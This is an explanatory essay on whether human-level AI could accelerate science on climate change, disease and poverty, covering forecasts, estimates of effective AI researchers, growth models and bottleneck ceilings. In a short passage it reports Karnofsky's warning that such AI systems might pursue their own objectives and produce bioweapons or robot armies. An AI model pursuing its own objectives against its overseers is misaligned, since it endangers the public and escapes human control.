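# Whether human-level AI could speed up science on climate change, disease and poverty

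## The claim and the steps for testing it

Human-level AI is artificial intelligence that can do the intellectual work of a skilled human researcher across most fields, at a similar or lower cost. One of the main arguments for building it is that it would speed up science. New treatments, cheaper clean energy and better crops come largely from research, and researchers are scarce because each takes more than twenty years to raise and educate, and then works on one thing at a time. A computer program can be copied and run as many times as the available chips allow. If a program could do a researcher's work, the supply of researchers would depend on chips and electricity instead of births and universities, and problems that need scientific advances (climate change, disease and poverty are the usual examples) would be solved sooner.

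The number of human scientists is growing, but slowly. It rose about 13.7% worldwide between 2014 and 2018, according to Global Issues' *UNESCO report highlights need for greater investment, diversity in science* (2021). That is about 3.3% a year, and at that rate the number would double in a little over twenty years.

### Capacity, output and progress

Research capacity is the amount of skilled research work that people and machines together can do in a year. The UNESCO figures that Our World in Data (2025) publishes measure the human part in "full-time equivalents", the hours a person spends on research divided by the hours in a normal working year. Two lecturers who each spend half their time on research therefore count as one researcher.

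There is no agreed unit for measuring the work machines do. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, has tried the eight-hour "agent workday", where an agent is an AI system that carries out a task of many steps on its own. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (DeBardeleben, 2026) repeats OpenAI's figure that, by mid-August 2026, the company's research organisation used 3.1 agent workdays for every human workday. This measures how long programs run. It would amount to a fourfold rise in capacity only if a program did as much skilled work in eight hours as a person does in a day, which the figure doesn't show. DeBardeleben, who works at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States, also cautions that throughput does not necessarily lead to scientific progress.

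Research output is the papers, proofs, candidate drugs and designs that researchers produce. Progress on climate change, disease and poverty means emissions avoided, people cured and incomes raised. A large amount of output can bring very little progress. DeBardeleben imagines a search for a material that can survive an extreme environment. Agents propose 10,000 compositions, simulations cut these to forty, the programme picks six to make, and there is only enough instrument time to measure two. The search has produced 10,000 ideas, but it yields no progress until somebody measures the two samples, finds that one works and builds something out of it. *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery* (2026) makes a related distinction between using AI to advance knowledge and using it merely to produce papers faster.

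### Three statements of the argument

An early version of the argument was about human scientists rather than artificial ones. In *Three Ways to Advance Science*, a short talk for the journal Nature's podcast, the philosopher Bostrom (2008) imagined a cheap and safe drug that improved everyone's thinking by 1%. Hardly anyone would notice the gain in a single person. But the world had about 10 million scientists, and 1% of 10 million is 100,000, so inventing the drug would speed up scientific progress by roughly as much as adding 100,000 scientists. Bostrom's wider point was that a modest contribution to every field can be worth more than a deep contribution to one. People who expect a great deal from AI in science tend to reason the same way.

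The arithmetic assumes that thinking 1% better produces 1% more science. It also assumes that scientists' contributions add up, so that 100,000 newcomers achieve as much as 100,000 average scientists already at work, without repeating each other's experiments. Even then, adding 100,000 scientists, or 1% of the total, only shortens a hundred years of research to ninety-nine. Halving the time would take 10 million additional scientists, and making research ten times as fast would take 90 million. No education system can supply that many, so the next step in the argument concerns minds that can be copied.

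In *Forecasting Transformative AI, Part 1* (2021), Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, described AI systems that can automate essentially all of the human activities needed to speed up science and technology. He called this PASTA, for "Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement". It could be one system or many working together, so no single machine needs every human ability. Unlike Bostrom's drug, PASTA involves a feedback loop. PASTA systems could copy themselves, run at different speeds, and work on better and cheaper ways to make more PASTA systems. More ideas would then lead to more artificial researchers, who would have more ideas. Karnofsky argued that the computers of 2021 could not start this loop because people still had to do some of the steps and the number of people grows slowly.

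The argument depends heavily on the phrase "essentially all" in the definition. A system that meets the definition leaves no human step to slow the work, so the premise already partly assumes the conclusion that progress would be explosive. If a system falls short of the definition by doing only nine-tenths of the work, that conclusion needs a separate argument.

The best-known version comes from the head of Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude. Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay of October 2024, defines "powerful AI" as a system with these properties:

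- It is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields.
- It can use a computer in every way that a person working remotely can, and can direct laboratory equipment or people from a distance.
- It carries out tasks of hours, days or weeks on its own, and asks for clarification when it needs to.
- Its owner can run millions of copies, each working at roughly ten to a hundred times human speed, separately or together.

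Amodei's summary is a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". That is much more capable than human-level AI, so conclusions about it do not necessarily apply to a machine that equals a competent researcher.

The essay's main forecast is 50 to 100 years of progress in biology within 5 to 10 years, a tenfold speed-up. Amodei starts from an estimate that more than half of progress in the field comes from major discoveries, often new ways to measure or alter living things, made about once a year. He argues that ingenuity is the main limit on the rate of these discoveries. A few people make them, often the same people repeatedly, frequently on small budgets and years after they became possible. Biologists had known of CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realize it could edit genes. Most such discoveries do not depend on one another, so many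 teams could pursue them at once. Amodei stops at tenfold because experiments take time and some have to follow others. He also lists further limits, from missing data to human institutions, and calls the figure a guess.

The CRISPR example is weaker evidence than it looks. Biologists spent part of those 25 years running experiments to find out what the sequences did in bacteria, and smarter researchers would still have needed some of those experiments.

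*The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) reaches the same tenfold figure by different reasoning. Suppose that 90% of scientific work is routine and 10% is a chain of insights that cannot be sped up. Even if the routine work became infinitely fast, research would go at most ten times as fast. But the paper calls a tenfold speed-up of routine work plausible, not an infinite one. Research would then take 19% of its old time (the 10% plus a tenth of the 90%), which is a little over five times as fast. The paper also disagrees with Amodei more fundamentally, because it holds that extra agents cannot speed up the insights at all, whereas he expects them to come ten times as often.

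In a podcast interview on 6 December 2026, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, went further, suggesting that one year of AI-assisted research could rival 100 to 1,000 years of progress, as reported in EconoTimes' *Sam Altman Says AI Could Compress Scientific Progress*. Amodei had been "very skeptical" of 100 years of progress in one year. Both men lead companies that sell AI, and neither based his forecast on a measured speed-up of science as a whole.

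### What AI can do as of December 2026

Amodei thought that powerful AI might arrive as early as 2026, and AI now fits part of his description. AI systems have solved famous open problems in mathematics. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI, measures the length of tasks that models can complete by how long those tasks take humans. This length doubled every four months in METR's original results, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The November update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and some abilities are still improving exponentially. AI's judgement lags behind. When METR had models design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America. The best model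 scored 64% on Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026), a test of interpreting scientific images. Reliability is also uneven. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, found that the five best models answer 96% to 98% of easy questions correctly on a single try, but average about 86% when they must get a question and its close variants right every time. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared benchmark trends with data on real work inside OpenAI and Google, and calculated that the trends overstate the length of tasks that AI completes 80% of the time, by a factor of 33 at OpenAI and 41 at Google. On this evidence, AI is not yet human-level across most fields, though it already outdoes most researchers at some of their work. The gap may close quickly. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, expect AI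 that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown.

### Four links, each of which can fail

The argument runs from copyable minds to a better world by way of four separate claims:

1. AI adds research capacity.
2. More capacity speeds up discovery.
3. Discoveries become solutions in use.
4. The result is good on balance.

AI can pass every test and still add little research capacity. An agent that drafts an analysis in ten minutes saves no time if a scientist then spends two days finding its mistakes. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) argues that computation can run in parallel but human judgement has to proceed one decision after another, so people set the pace for as long as they do the judging. A comparison of research groups could refute the claim that AI adds capacity if it showed that groups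 which use AI heavily do not finish more sound work in a year than similar groups which don't, once supervision hours and the cost of chips are counted.

Extra capacity might also fail to produce discoveries, because research tends to get harder as a field uses up its easier questions. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) accepts this but argues that it would take a strong assumption to conclude that hundreds of thousands or millions of artificial researchers would have a negligible effect. That seems right, but the effect could still be far less than tenfold. Its size depends on how much of research is thinking. DeBardeleben considers the objection that capable machines would also make choosing and checking easier, since both involve reasoning, and answers that reasoning cannot supply a measurement that nobody has made.

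METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides the closest thing to a direct estimate, but it covers only AI research. Lifland and colleagues summarise it as finding that AI progress at Anthropic runs at about twice its historical rate, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times would be unsurprising, and that AI accounts for perhaps four-fifths of the acceleration. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The figure also may not apply to biology or energy, because much of AI research consists of experiments run on computers. This step in the argument would fail if a field's research capacity multiplied but the field settled its open questions no faster than before.

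A discovery must be verified and deployed before it helps anyone. Verification means checking by proof, experiment or trial that a proposed result is true, and deployment means putting a known solution to use at the scale the problem requires. *The human side of AI-driven discovery*, from the global health organisation PATH, argues that AI can generate promising hypotheses rapidly but that proving they work takes much longer. Altman concedes this for medicine, saying in an interview reported by EconoTimes that a drug candidate found within weeks would still face trials, manufacturing and regulatory approval. Amodei argues that new medicines generally do reach patients once developed, unlike technologies such as nuclear power, which work but have met resistance. If so, the link between discovery and use may hold for disease and fail elsewhere. Evidence against the link would be a growing stock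 of proven but unused solutions, or a wait between discovery and wide use that does not get shorter.

Faster science could deliver all of this and still do more harm than good, as people who make the argument acknowledge. Karnofsky warns that PASTA could lead to devastating bioweapons or robot armies, whether people direct the systems or the systems pursue their own objectives. Fortune (2026) reports that Amodei wrote in another essay, in January 2026, that powerful AI may pose "the single most serious national security threat" in a century. This link would break if dangerous knowledge were seen to reach people or systems that will misuse it before anyone has built the defences. In the worst cases, that evidence would come too late to be useful, so the judgement has to rest on early signs and argument.

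If each of the four links has an 80% chance of holding, given that the earlier ones hold, the whole argument has about a 41% chance (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.41). A link can also hold only partly. A tenfold rise in capacity might produce a threefold rise in discoveries and a much smaller rise in patients treated. The consequences of failure also depend on which link fails. If AI adds no capacity, or if discoveries go unused, the world has spent money and electricity but is otherwise roughly where it was. If the danger outweighs the benefit, more capacity and faster discovery make things worse.

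## How many researchers AI would add, and how much progress they would buy

The research capacity that AI adds is usually measured in effective researchers, the number of human researchers whose work would equal that of a given set of AI systems. No company publishes this number, and estimating it from chips involves one very uncertain step. Estimating progress from it requires a formula from growth economics, with two parameters that economists have argued about for thirty years.

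### Counting effective researchers

Language models read and write text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The count compares the tokens that the available chips can produce in a day with the tokens it takes to do a person's day of work. It has four inputs:

- Computing power is the number of chips that run finished models. Engineers call this work inference, and it competes for chips with the training of new models.
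- Computing per hour of work is the number of tokens a model uses to do what a person does in an hour, times the computation each token takes.
- Running speed is how fast each copy of the model works compared with a person.
- Quality is the value of the model's work compared with a researcher's work on the same task.

*How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI's use of computing, applies the method to GPT-5 in 2025. It estimates that OpenAI had about 480,000 "H100 equivalents" for inference (one equivalent is the computing power of an Nvidia H100 chip), and that GPT-5 produced about 19 trillion tokens a day. People think at about 380 words a minute, or roughly 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day. Dividing GPT-5's daily output by that figure gives about 80 million workers. But GPT-5 needed between 100,000 and 1 million tokens for software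 tasks that take a person an hour. At that rate, a workday takes 800,000 to 8 million tokens, and the same output gives only 2.4 to 24 million workers. Epoch AI's combined estimate was 7 million, with a 90% range from 400,000 to about 300 million, and it covers only the tasks that GPT-5 can do.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) has newer figures for the chips. With these, the calculation goes as follows:

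1. OpenAI had about 1.74 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025 and used roughly half of them, or 870,000, for inference.
2. At the earlier rate of about 40 million tokens per H100 equivalent per day, these produce 35 trillion tokens a day.
3. If a workday takes 2.5 million tokens, near the middle of the range for software tasks, that is the daily output of 14 million workers.
4. If OpenAI gave a tenth of this to science, science would gain 1.4 million workers.
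5. If their work were half as good as a human researcher's, they would amount to 700,000 effective researchers.

The tenth and the half are assumptions, used only to show the method. On these assumptions, a single company could add about 700,000 AI researchers to the 10 million scientists in Bostrom's example, an increase of about 7%. OpenAI quadrupled its computing power in both 2024 and 2025, and quadrupling it again would raise the number of AI researchers to 2.8 million.

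The speed at which the copies run has little effect on their total output. The same chips can run 1.4 million copies at human speed or 140,000 copies at ten times human speed, and they produce about the same number of tokens either way. Speed matters when each step depends on the one before, because the work can't be split among slower copies. A copy running at ten times human speed can finish a long chain of reasoning in a tenth of the time.

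The number of tokens in a workday is the least certain input. The estimates above run from 240,000 to 8 million, a factor of 33, whereas the 90% range for OpenAI's chips spans less than a factor of two. *AI energy forecasts may be missing large scale inference* also describes tokens per unit of useful work as poorly measured. An agent that rereads long files at every step might use 30 million tokens in a workday, which would reduce the 700,000 effective researchers to about 60,000. Instead of counting tokens, some earlier estimates divided the available computing power by that of a human brain. Epoch AI notes that this method would have given OpenAI only about 100,000 workers in 2025, a seventieth of Epoch's own figure.

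A single number may not be able to represent the quality of AI's work. A quality of one half could mean that AI does everything half as well as a researcher, or that it does half the tasks perfectly and the rest not at all, which would leave people with a lot to do. Cunningham (2026), in *Expenditure on Agents*, argues that today's agents mostly either do a task more cheaply than people or cannot do it at all. *AI's capability improvements haven't come from it getting more expensive* puts the cost of using AI at roughly 3% of the human cost for tasks that a leading model completes half the time. Yet models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments in METR's November tests, Newsroom America reported.

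Even so, a shortage of chips probably wouldn't prevent AI from doubling the world's scientific workforce. At 2.5 million tokens per workday, matching 10 million people would take about 625,000 H100 equivalents. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the world's working stock at around 16 million at the end of 2025, so AI scientists would need about 4% of the total. At 30 million tokens per workday, they would need nearly half. The calculation assumes that human-level AI would need no more computation per token than GPT-5 did, but a more capable model could easily need several times as much.

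### How fast the number grows

*From AGI to ASI*, written mostly by researchers at Google DeepMind, multiplies three trends from the past decade. Computing per dollar has risen about 1.5-fold a year, spending on chips has risen about 2.5-fold, and better algorithms have cut the computation needed for a given result about threefold. Together they give growth of 11.25-fold a year, or roughly tenfold. Ten years at the rounded rate would increase what the world's chips can do 10-billion-fold. If spending stopped growing, the computing cost of a fixed job would still fall at least fourfold a year, so a job costing $1 billion today would cost about a quarter of a million dollars in six years. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* estimates that actual prices have fallen faster, by about 13-fold a year since 2023 for a given level of performance, though some of that fall comes from companies competing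 for customers.

*From AGI to ASI* cites a higher estimate from MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025). They calculate that, if trends continue until AI does as much research work as people, its research effort will then grow at least 25-fold a year. A factor of 2.5 comes from growth in the chips used for inference, and a factor of ten comes from models of a given ability becoming cheaper to run, which they infer largely from progress in training. In their cautious scenario, training runs stop growing, but AI's research effort still rises fivefold a year, or about ten-million-fold in a decade.

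All of these rates are far higher than the 3 or 4% a year at which the human research workforce grows. The comparison is a little unfair to people, though, because the AI figure includes the effects of faster computers and better software. Human researchers also get these every year, but a headcount leaves them out.

The growth in chips will also be hard to sustain. According to Epoch AI, the world's stock of AI computing roughly tripled in 2025, while OpenAI's quadrupled because it took a larger share of the total. Once the leading companies use most of the world's AI chips, fourfold growth would require investment to more than double each year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion. Most of the growth in AI labour would then have to come from efficiency. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) likens efficiency gains to growth in the population of automated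 researchers, since each gain lets the same chips do the work of more researchers. Published estimates of how fast efficiency improves differ by a factor of ten.

### From researchers to progress

Economists usually describe research with a formula like this one:

rate of progress = constant × S^λ × Z^φ

S is the number of researchers, counting both people and effective researchers. Z is the state of the art, such as the number of transistors on a chip, the yield of a crop or the productivity of a whole economy. The rate of progress is how much Z rises in a year. The constant covers everything else that affects how productive research is.

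The crowding parameter, λ, measures how much progress speeds up when more researchers work at the same time. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is below 1, the gain is smaller because some of their work is duplicated, as when five laboratories race to find the same gene.

The difficulty parameter, φ, describes how past progress affects further progress. It is above zero if earlier discoveries make new ones easier, by giving researchers better tools and more knowledge, and below zero if they make new ones harder, because the easier discoveries have already been made. The most important threshold is 1, because below it a constant number of researchers produces a smaller percentage improvement each year, even if each discovery makes the next one a little easier.

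*AI in Science* (Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, 2026) uses the simplest version, where both parameters equal 1 and a permanent rise in the number of researchers permanently raises the growth rate. It treats AI as a tool that raises the constant rather than as extra researchers. It also describes how widely economists disagree. Daron Acemoglu estimates that AI will raise productivity by at most 0.55% over ten years. He leaves out changes to how science is done because he thinks large ones are unlikely in that time. Charles Jones has explored a scenario in which AI speeds up innovation so much that the economy grows by perhaps 10% a year.

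If AI made the total number of researchers ten times larger overnight, the rate of progress would at first rise by a factor of 10^λ. That factor is 10 if λ is 1, 5.6 if λ is 0.75, and 2.5 if λ is 0.4.

If φ is below 1, this speed-up is temporary. As Z rises, further percentage gains get harder, until growth falls back to its old rate. By then, a tenfold increase in researchers has raised Z to 10^(λ/(1−φ)) times what it would otherwise have been. If (1−φ)/λ is 3, this factor is the cube root of 10, so technology ends up about 2.2 times better. A ratio of 3 is realistic for a whole economy. MacAskill and Moorhouse use 3.2, based on American data since 1930.

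The table shows the first ten years after such a jump. It assumes a ratio of 3, and that the number of researchers would have grown by 4.3% a year without the jump and grows at the same rate after it.

| λ | Speed-up at the start | Speed-up after ten years | Progress in the first ten years, measured in years at the old pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 times | 2.4 times | 43 |
| 0.75 | 5.6 times | 2.5 times | 35 |
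| 0.4 | 2.5 times | 2.0 times | 22 |

In all three cases the lead eventually approaches 54 years, which is how long the workforce would have taken to grow tenfold by itself. That would be a very large gain for someone with a disease that doctors cannot yet treat. But even with no crowding, it falls short of Amodei's 50 to 100 years of progress within a decade.

To match that forecast, the research workforce would have to keep growing about ten times as fast as before, or more than 40% a year, so that progress stays at ten times its old rate. The number of human researchers cannot grow that quickly, but AI labour might. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that a century of progress in a decade would require total research effort to rise about 600-fold over the decade. Research effort grows far more than that in their cautious scenario, so they think such a decade is more likely than not, even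 after allowing for slow experiments and scarce equipment.

This applies the formula far beyond the American data behind it, which cover a rise in research effort of about 23-fold. Nobody has observed a ten-million-fold rise. MacAskill and Moorhouse try an alternative in which progress depends on the logarithm of the number of researchers. It behaves like a λ of 0.75 at today's numbers, but further increases yield less and less. A ten-million-fold rise then makes progress about 13 times faster, compared with almost 180,000 times faster at first under a constant λ of 0.75. They concede that their conclusion is no longer clear under the logarithmic version, especially once the growing difficulty of research is included.

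If the number of chips stops growing, AI labour can keep multiplying only if AI improves its own efficiency fast enough. Tadepalli studies this for AI research, holding the number of chips and people fixed. Progress accelerates if the supply of AI labour doubles more than once each time the total research done so far doubles, and slows if it doubles less than once. Tadepalli's central estimate is 1.07 doublings, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52. AI also has to take over new kinds of tasks quickly enough, and both conditions held in 49% of Tadepalli's simulations. On the evidence so far, AI labour is about as likely as not to keep multiplying without more chips.

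### Are ideas getting harder to find?

The best-known evidence that φ is below 1 comes from *Are ideas getting harder to find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020), which compared the growth of various technologies with the number of researchers working on them. The number of transistors on a computer chip doubled about every two years for more than forty years, but by the end of that period each doubling took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

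The working-paper version, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, explains the method in detail. Research productivity is the growth rate of a technology divided by the number of researchers. For the economy as a whole, the number of researchers is spending on research and other intellectual products divided by the pay of highly educated workers, so it measures how many people the budget could hire. Bloom and colleagues found falling research productivity almost everywhere:

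- For computer chips it fell by about 6.8% a year.
- For the yields of maize, soybeans, cotton and wheat it fell by about 5% a year, and at a similar rate for reductions in deaths from cancer and heart disease.
- It fell in more than 85% of the companies in their sample, by an average of around 10% a year.
- For the American economy it fell by a factor of 41 between the 1930s and the 2000s, while research effort rose by a factor of 23.

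The factor of 41 mostly reflects the 23-fold rise in research effort. Productivity growth, the output of this research, fell by less than half.

Research productivity across the whole economy has fallen steeply since the 1930s, even though the figures include every new industry that appeared after that. This is evidence against the objection that research gets harder only within each technology, and not as a whole, because new technologies replace those that reach their limits, as electricity followed steam.

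However, the figures don't show how much of the decline comes from duplication and how much from growing difficulty. If λ is 0.75, 23 times as many researchers working at once do only 10.5 times as much useful work, so duplication explains part of the decline and growing difficulty explains less of it. The ratio (1−φ)/λ is near 3 either way. The eventual lead of 54 years is therefore better founded than any of the initial speed-ups, which depend on λ alone.

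### More papers without more progress

*Could AI slow science?*, by Narayanan and Kapoor, is more pessimistic. The number of scientific papers published each year grew about 500-fold between 1900 and 2015, and the seven countries that spend most on research quadrupled their spending between 2000 and 2021. Yet progress, as far as anyone can measure it, stayed constant or slowed. Scientists who compared Nobel Prize discoveries from the 1910s to the 1980s rated the later ones about as important as the earlier ones. The share of Nobel-winning discoveries that came from the previous 20 years fell from about 90% in 1970 to half in 2015.

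Narayanan and Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, doubt that the easy discoveries have run out, because new fields keep opening up with more of them. They suspect that producing papers faster is part of the problem. Scientists can read only so much, so when papers flood a field, they fall back on work that is already famous, and new ideas are less likely to be noticed. Universities also reward the number of papers, so researchers choose safe projects. Using AI to write more papers would then be like widening a motorway when the delay is at a toll booth. In the formula, λ would fall as S rises, and could become negative.

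Narayanan and Kapoor also worry about errors. Machine learning had already led to mistakes in more than 600 papers across 30 fields before chatbots became common. Of more than 400 papers that used AI to diagnose COVID-19, none produced a clinically useful tool. If researchers build on faulty results, the extra output wastes their time. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI could also help catch errors by checking papers and rerunning other people's code.

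Part of this can reasonably be disputed. Every measure of progress is disputable, as Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say. For example, one well-known index of how disruptive papers are doesn't count AlphaFold, the AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, as disruptive. Narayanan and Kapoor consider it very clear that progress has slowed relative to the resources that go into it, but less clear that it has slowed overall. Similarly, the blog Nintil points out that Bloom and colleagues take it as given that chips and crops are improving as usual, then calculate how much research that improvement takes. *Draft for comment*, an essay on the same paper, argues that ideas can get harder to find without growth ending. Clancy's *Innovation gets (mostly) harder* reviews further studies, and its title, including the "mostly", is a fair summary of the field.

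The measure of progress matters too. Bloom and colleagues define an idea as something that improves a technology by a constant percentage, so going from 10 billion transistors to 20 billion counts as the same amount of progress as going from 1,000 to 2,000. They say a more accurate title for their paper might ask whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve. For some problems, a percentage is the wrong measure. The first vaccine for a disease is a single success, and it isn't obvious how to express it as growth.

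Limited attention is less of a problem for AI researchers than for people, because a model can read several books in seconds and could pick up papers that people have neglected. But people still decide which results to trust and which projects to fund, at least for now, and adding chips does not give them more time to read. AI would help most by sorting and checking what science already produces, but most organisations that buy AI for research are buying it to produce more.

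### What one company's speed-up implies

The formula can also give the number of researchers that would explain an observed speed-up. METR's estimate that the pace of AI progress at Anthropic has about doubled allows a rough calculation. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 with other companies' models included. Lifland and colleagues attribute a speed-up of about 1.7 times to AI.

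A speed-up of 1.7 times takes about twice as much research labour if λ is 0.75, and nearly four times as much if λ is 0.4. So AI has had roughly the effect of adding one to three more research staffs the size of Anthropic's. Epoch AI put the combined workforce of all the leading AI companies at around 10,000 in 2025, so AI has probably added the equivalent of thousands of researchers.

The token count gives a very different answer. Anthropic had about 1.19 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025, and if half of them ran models, the method above would give the company more than 9 million workers. Most of that capacity serves customers, which explains a large part of the gap. Some of the rest must come from tasks that AI cannot do and from experiments that wait for chips. Another possible explanation is that a million copies of one model are worth much less than a million researchers.

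### Whether copies count as many minds or as one

One reason to count copies separately is that researchers rarely all attempt the same thing. One copy can analyse the data from an experiment while another designs the next one, and both jobs get done even if the copies are identical. A laboratory that could duplicate its best scientist would surely do so, because otherwise it would have to hire progressively weaker applicants. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite Ekerdt and Wu (2024), who attribute about half of the apparent crowding among human researchers to this decline in ability. The millionth copy of a model is as able as the first, so λ could be closer to 1 for AI than for people.

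*From AGI to ASI* notes that a program's memories can be copied along with its code, and that copies can pass on what they learn directly. Human groups, which can't do this, often spend months on an approach that another group has already tried and never written up. AI researchers could avoid this repetition by keeping a common record of failures.

The case against is that copies share their blind spots. Suppose one attempt at a problem has a 10% chance of success. Ten independent attempts have a 65% chance of at least one success. If the copies think so much alike that they all succeed or all fail together, the chance stays at 10%, even with a thousand copies. Real models fall somewhere in between, because they choose their words partly at random and respond to different instructions. Narayanan and Kapoor fear that AI could have a similar effect on the people who use it, making each researcher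 more creative but the group as a whole less so. Sharing memories may make copies think even more alike, since they would all have learned the same lessons.

Tadepalli has another objection, which would hold even if the copies were quite unlike each other. The standard formula implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. This is hard to believe, because some problems need an insight that none of the students would have. Cunningham's evidence suggests that AI agents have the same limitation. They solve many problems cheaply, but past a certain point spending more on them achieves very little, so returns diminish faster than they do for people.

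However, the expensive AI runs behind recent proofs in mathematics suggest that when a computer can check the answers, adding more AI work can keep helping even after a large amount has been done. Wrong attempts then use up only computing time, and one success among thousands is enough.

The two sides are partly describing different kinds of work. When a job divides into separate pieces, such as screening 10,000 compounds or translating a large program into another language, each copy of a model should add almost as much as a separate mind would. But many copies may be little better than one at choosing a research direction or noticing that everyone has made the same wrong assumption. A direct test would be to give many copies of one model and a mixture of different models the same unsolved problems and the same budget. If the mixture solved many more of them, companies could recover some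 of what is lost by using identical copies, though they would have to train more than one model.

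## How far the tasks AI cannot do hold research back

A biologist's work consists of many different tasks, such as choosing a question, designing an experiment, growing cells, running instruments and analysing the results. The formula in the previous section treats research as a single kind of work, so adding researchers always gets more of it done. But if a million AI researchers could do everything except grow the cells, they would soon design more experiments than there were cells to run them on. Growing cells would then be a bottleneck, a step that holds back the whole process when the other steps speed up.

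Aghion, Jones and Jones applied this idea to AI in an early paper on economic growth. They took it from economist William Baumol's "cost disease" and concluded that growth is limited by work that is essential but hard to improve.

### Research as a set of tasks

In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025), Benjamin Jones modelled how much bottlenecks would slow research. In his model, progress towards any goal, from a cancer drug to a piece of software, requires many tasks. People can do all of these tasks, and machines, which include microscopes and centrifuges as well as AI, can do some of them. A laboratory uses a machine for a task if the machine gets more done per dollar than a person would.

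The rate of progress depends on the average amount of work done across the tasks, and the kind of average matters a lot. Suppose someone walks one kilometre at 1 km/h and drives the next at 100 km/h. The ordinary average of the two speeds is 50.5 km/h, but the whole trip takes just over an hour, so the actual average speed is 1.98 km/h, the harmonic mean of the two. A faster car could never raise this above 2 km/h, because the walk alone takes an hour.

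The model has three main measures:

- The automation share is the fraction of the research tasks now done by people that AI takes over. Jones's formulas use the fraction left to people, ρ, so the automation share is 1 − ρ.
- The productivity of AI is how much it gets done at the tasks it performs. What matters is how this compares with a person's work for the same money.
- The bottleneck parameter, θ, sets the kind of average. If θ is 1, it is the ordinary average and there are no bottlenecks. If θ is −1, it is the harmonic mean. The further θ falls below zero, the more the slowest tasks determine the total.

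### The ceiling on progress

If θ is below zero, there is a limit to how much AI can speed up research, even if it becomes infinitely good at its tasks:

highest possible speed-up = (ρ × (1 − s))^(−1/b), where b = θ/(θ − 1)

Here s is the share of research spending that goes to machines and everything besides labour. Jones sets it at one third, based on American and OECD figures. If θ is −1, b is one half and the formula simplifies to 2.25/ρ².

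An AI that took over no new tasks but made all existing machines infinitely productive would make research 2.25 times as fast. Machine tasks account for a third of the delay, so eliminating that delay would make research 1.5 times as fast. The money previously spent on machines could then pay for 50% more human work, which would speed up the remaining tasks by another factor of 1.5.

Even this estimate is optimistic, because AI cannot replace particle accelerators, chemicals or laboratory buildings. If AI perfects only half of the machine tasks, the speed-up is a factor of 1.44. Jones points out that this would still matter a great deal. If productivity grew by 2.6% a year instead of 1.8%, living standards after 150 years would be about 50 times today's, instead of about 15 times.

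Taking over people's tasks has a much larger effect. If AI takes over half of them, people can put twice the effort into each remaining task, and progress speeds up by another factor of four, raising the ceiling from 2.25 to 9. The ceiling is 4 if AI takes over 25% of human tasks, 36 at 75%, and 225 at 90%.

These figures still assume that every existing machine becomes perfect, including the microscopes. Without that assumption, the ceiling for θ = −1 is 1/s², where s is the share of today's spending that goes to tasks AI cannot perfect. The table applies this rule, again assuming that a third of spending goes to machines.

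| Share of human tasks AI takes over | Ceiling if all existing machine tasks become perfect | Ceiling if half of them do | Ceiling if none do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.25 | 1.44 | 1 |
| 25% | 4 | 2.25 | 1.44 |
| 50% | 9 | 4 | 2.25 |
| 75% | 36 | 9 | 4 |
| 90% | 225 | 18 | 6.25 |

In a field that depends heavily on equipment and materials, an AI that did 90% of researchers' work perfectly might speed up progress about sixfold, not 225-fold.

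Real AI will also not be infinitely productive. Suppose machines already do half of all research tasks, as in Jones's examples, and AI takes over 90% of the rest. Jones's full formula then gives a speed-up of about 14 times if machines become ten times as productive as they are now, but only about 2 times if their productivity stays the same.

The model holds the research budget, wages and the price of machines fixed, so the ceilings are speed-ups per dollar. Doubling the budget would double the rate of progress, because the model leaves out crowding (λ = 1). If AI made research a better investment, governments and companies might well spend more on it, and total progress could exceed the ceiling.

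However, the calculation also assumes that extra money and people can speed up whatever AI leaves undone. That is false for some of the most important bottlenecks. For example, hiring more biologists does not make mice age faster. If nothing can speed up the remaining tasks, each ceiling falls to its square root (again for θ = −1), so 4, 9, 36 and 225 become 2, 3, 6 and 15. The tenfold limit in *The Novelty Bottleneck* also assumes that nothing can speed up the remaining tasks, which make up 10% of the work.

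### How strong are the bottlenecks?

The ceilings are very sensitive to θ. If AI takes over half of human tasks and all existing machines become perfect, the ceiling is 27 for θ = −0.5, 9 for θ = −1 and about 5 for θ = −2. If AI takes over 90% of human tasks instead, the ceilings are 3,375, 225 and 58.

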